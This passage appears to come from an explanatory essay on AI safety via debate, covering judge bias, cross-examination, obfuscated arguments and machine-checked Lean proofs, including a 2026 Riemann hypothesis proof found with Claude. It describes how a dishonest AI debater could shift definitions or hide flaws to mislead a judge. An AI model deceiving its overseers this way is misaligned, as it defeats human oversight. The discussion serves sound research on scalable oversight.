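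The people who judge debates can share errors too, and adding more judges with the same bias would not correct them. One commenter asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving agreed that such a bias could make debate unsafe, and gave the example of researchers who are too hopeful about new safety schemes.

It is still unclear how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would naturally choose. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

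### Cross-examination and registered plans

In cross-examination, the opponent questions a saved copy of a debater. Barnes and Christiano specify that the copy must not know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, a safeguard similar to the one in a registered report.

A dishonest debater might benefit from defining "load" as the weight of ordinary traffic if the debate turns to one section, and as the weight of a traffic jam if it turns to another. The saved copy can't predict which definition will help, just as a psychologist who registers a plan can't predict which measure of memory will give a significant result. The debater must either settle the details in advance, which gives its opponent a fixed claim to attack, or risk contradicting itself. Prover-estimator debate has a related safeguard in its last round, when the prover must supply the final piece of evidence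 without seeing the rest of the debate.

This analogy fails in two ways. First, researchers register a plan before running the experiment, so the result may prove them wrong. A debater may already have the answer and a complete argument, so committing early does not expose it to a new test. Second, cross-examination detects only inconsistency, and a debater with an obfuscated argument can answer every question consistently because it has not located the flaw either.

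### Seventeen million lines that anyone can rerun

Some very long arguments that depend on every step being correct can pass even the simplest no-credit rule. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, and a single false step could invalidate it.

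Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program that does this is called a kernel. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
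2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several kernels, some of them written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Rerunning the check takes little computing time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and commands. The fastest kernel needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on a large computer, and another kernel took 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, with public scripts and a log of problems. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

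Proof-checking kernels need independent errors for the same reason that laboratories do. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that people run several kernels in the hope that a bug in one will not be in another. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that AI agents have become very effective at finding faults in Lean's kernel.

Claude helped find the proof and wrote one of the kernels under close human supervision, and Sutherland and Rubinstein used a version of Claude to run their checks. The risk of shared blind spots is limited because the kernels are ordinary programs that give the same result whoever runs them, and two of those that accepted the proof were older and written separately. Lean's official kernel also checked a proof that Claude's kernel cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent, though the compiled program could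 still contain a fault that this proof does not cover.

Even here, some checks failed for reasons unrelated to the proof. Two bundled kernels could not process it because they did not support one type of definition it used. Another reached a time limit on five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A crude rule might have counted these as failed replications, but the programs' output showed what had gone wrong, whereas researchers could not tell from a failed palladium cathode why it had failed.

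Mathematicians could give the proof full credit before they understood it. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with AI help, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on 13 statements it did not prove. A judge in a debate could likewise accept a machine-checked claim without following the argument or needing an opponent to look for flaws.

### Why most claims have no such checker

Few claims in a debate are already written in a form that a computer can check, and translating them can introduce errors. The Riemann hypothesis has a formal statement that experts have vetted, but to formalize "this bridge is safe," somebody would have to decide which loads, weather and materials to include. A computer could then prove a theorem about a bridge that differs from the real one. Zhang and colleagues warn of this mismatch between a formal theorem and the informal claim it is supposed to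 support.

Even in mathematics, Lean code can prove less than people assume. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. A sign error later led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. But AI-written Lean code also needs testing before anyone relies on it, and nobody had yet systematically tested the code for many of the papers that included it.

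Many arguments also depend on facts that no kernel can supply. A computer can confirm that a bolt of a given strength will hold, but not that the factory made the bolt to that strength. Similarly, a data editor can rerun a study's code without learning whether its participants existed. Other steps require judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a hypothetical review of whether caffeine helps students learn, in which someone must decide which studies have clear flaws. Researchers could write that decision into a formal rule, but people would then argue about the rule.

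Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the methods. Debaters would have to give a Lean proof for every mathematical claim and debate the rest under rules that require stable arguments. For the bridge, a computer would check the stress calculations, and the debaters would support their claims about the steel's strength with tests from several laboratories. This would help only if they could separate the two kinds of claim cleanly. If the bridge's safety depended on a single engineer's estimate of how fast the river will wear away its foundations, neither method would justify credit, and the judge should leave the question open until someone measures the riverbed.
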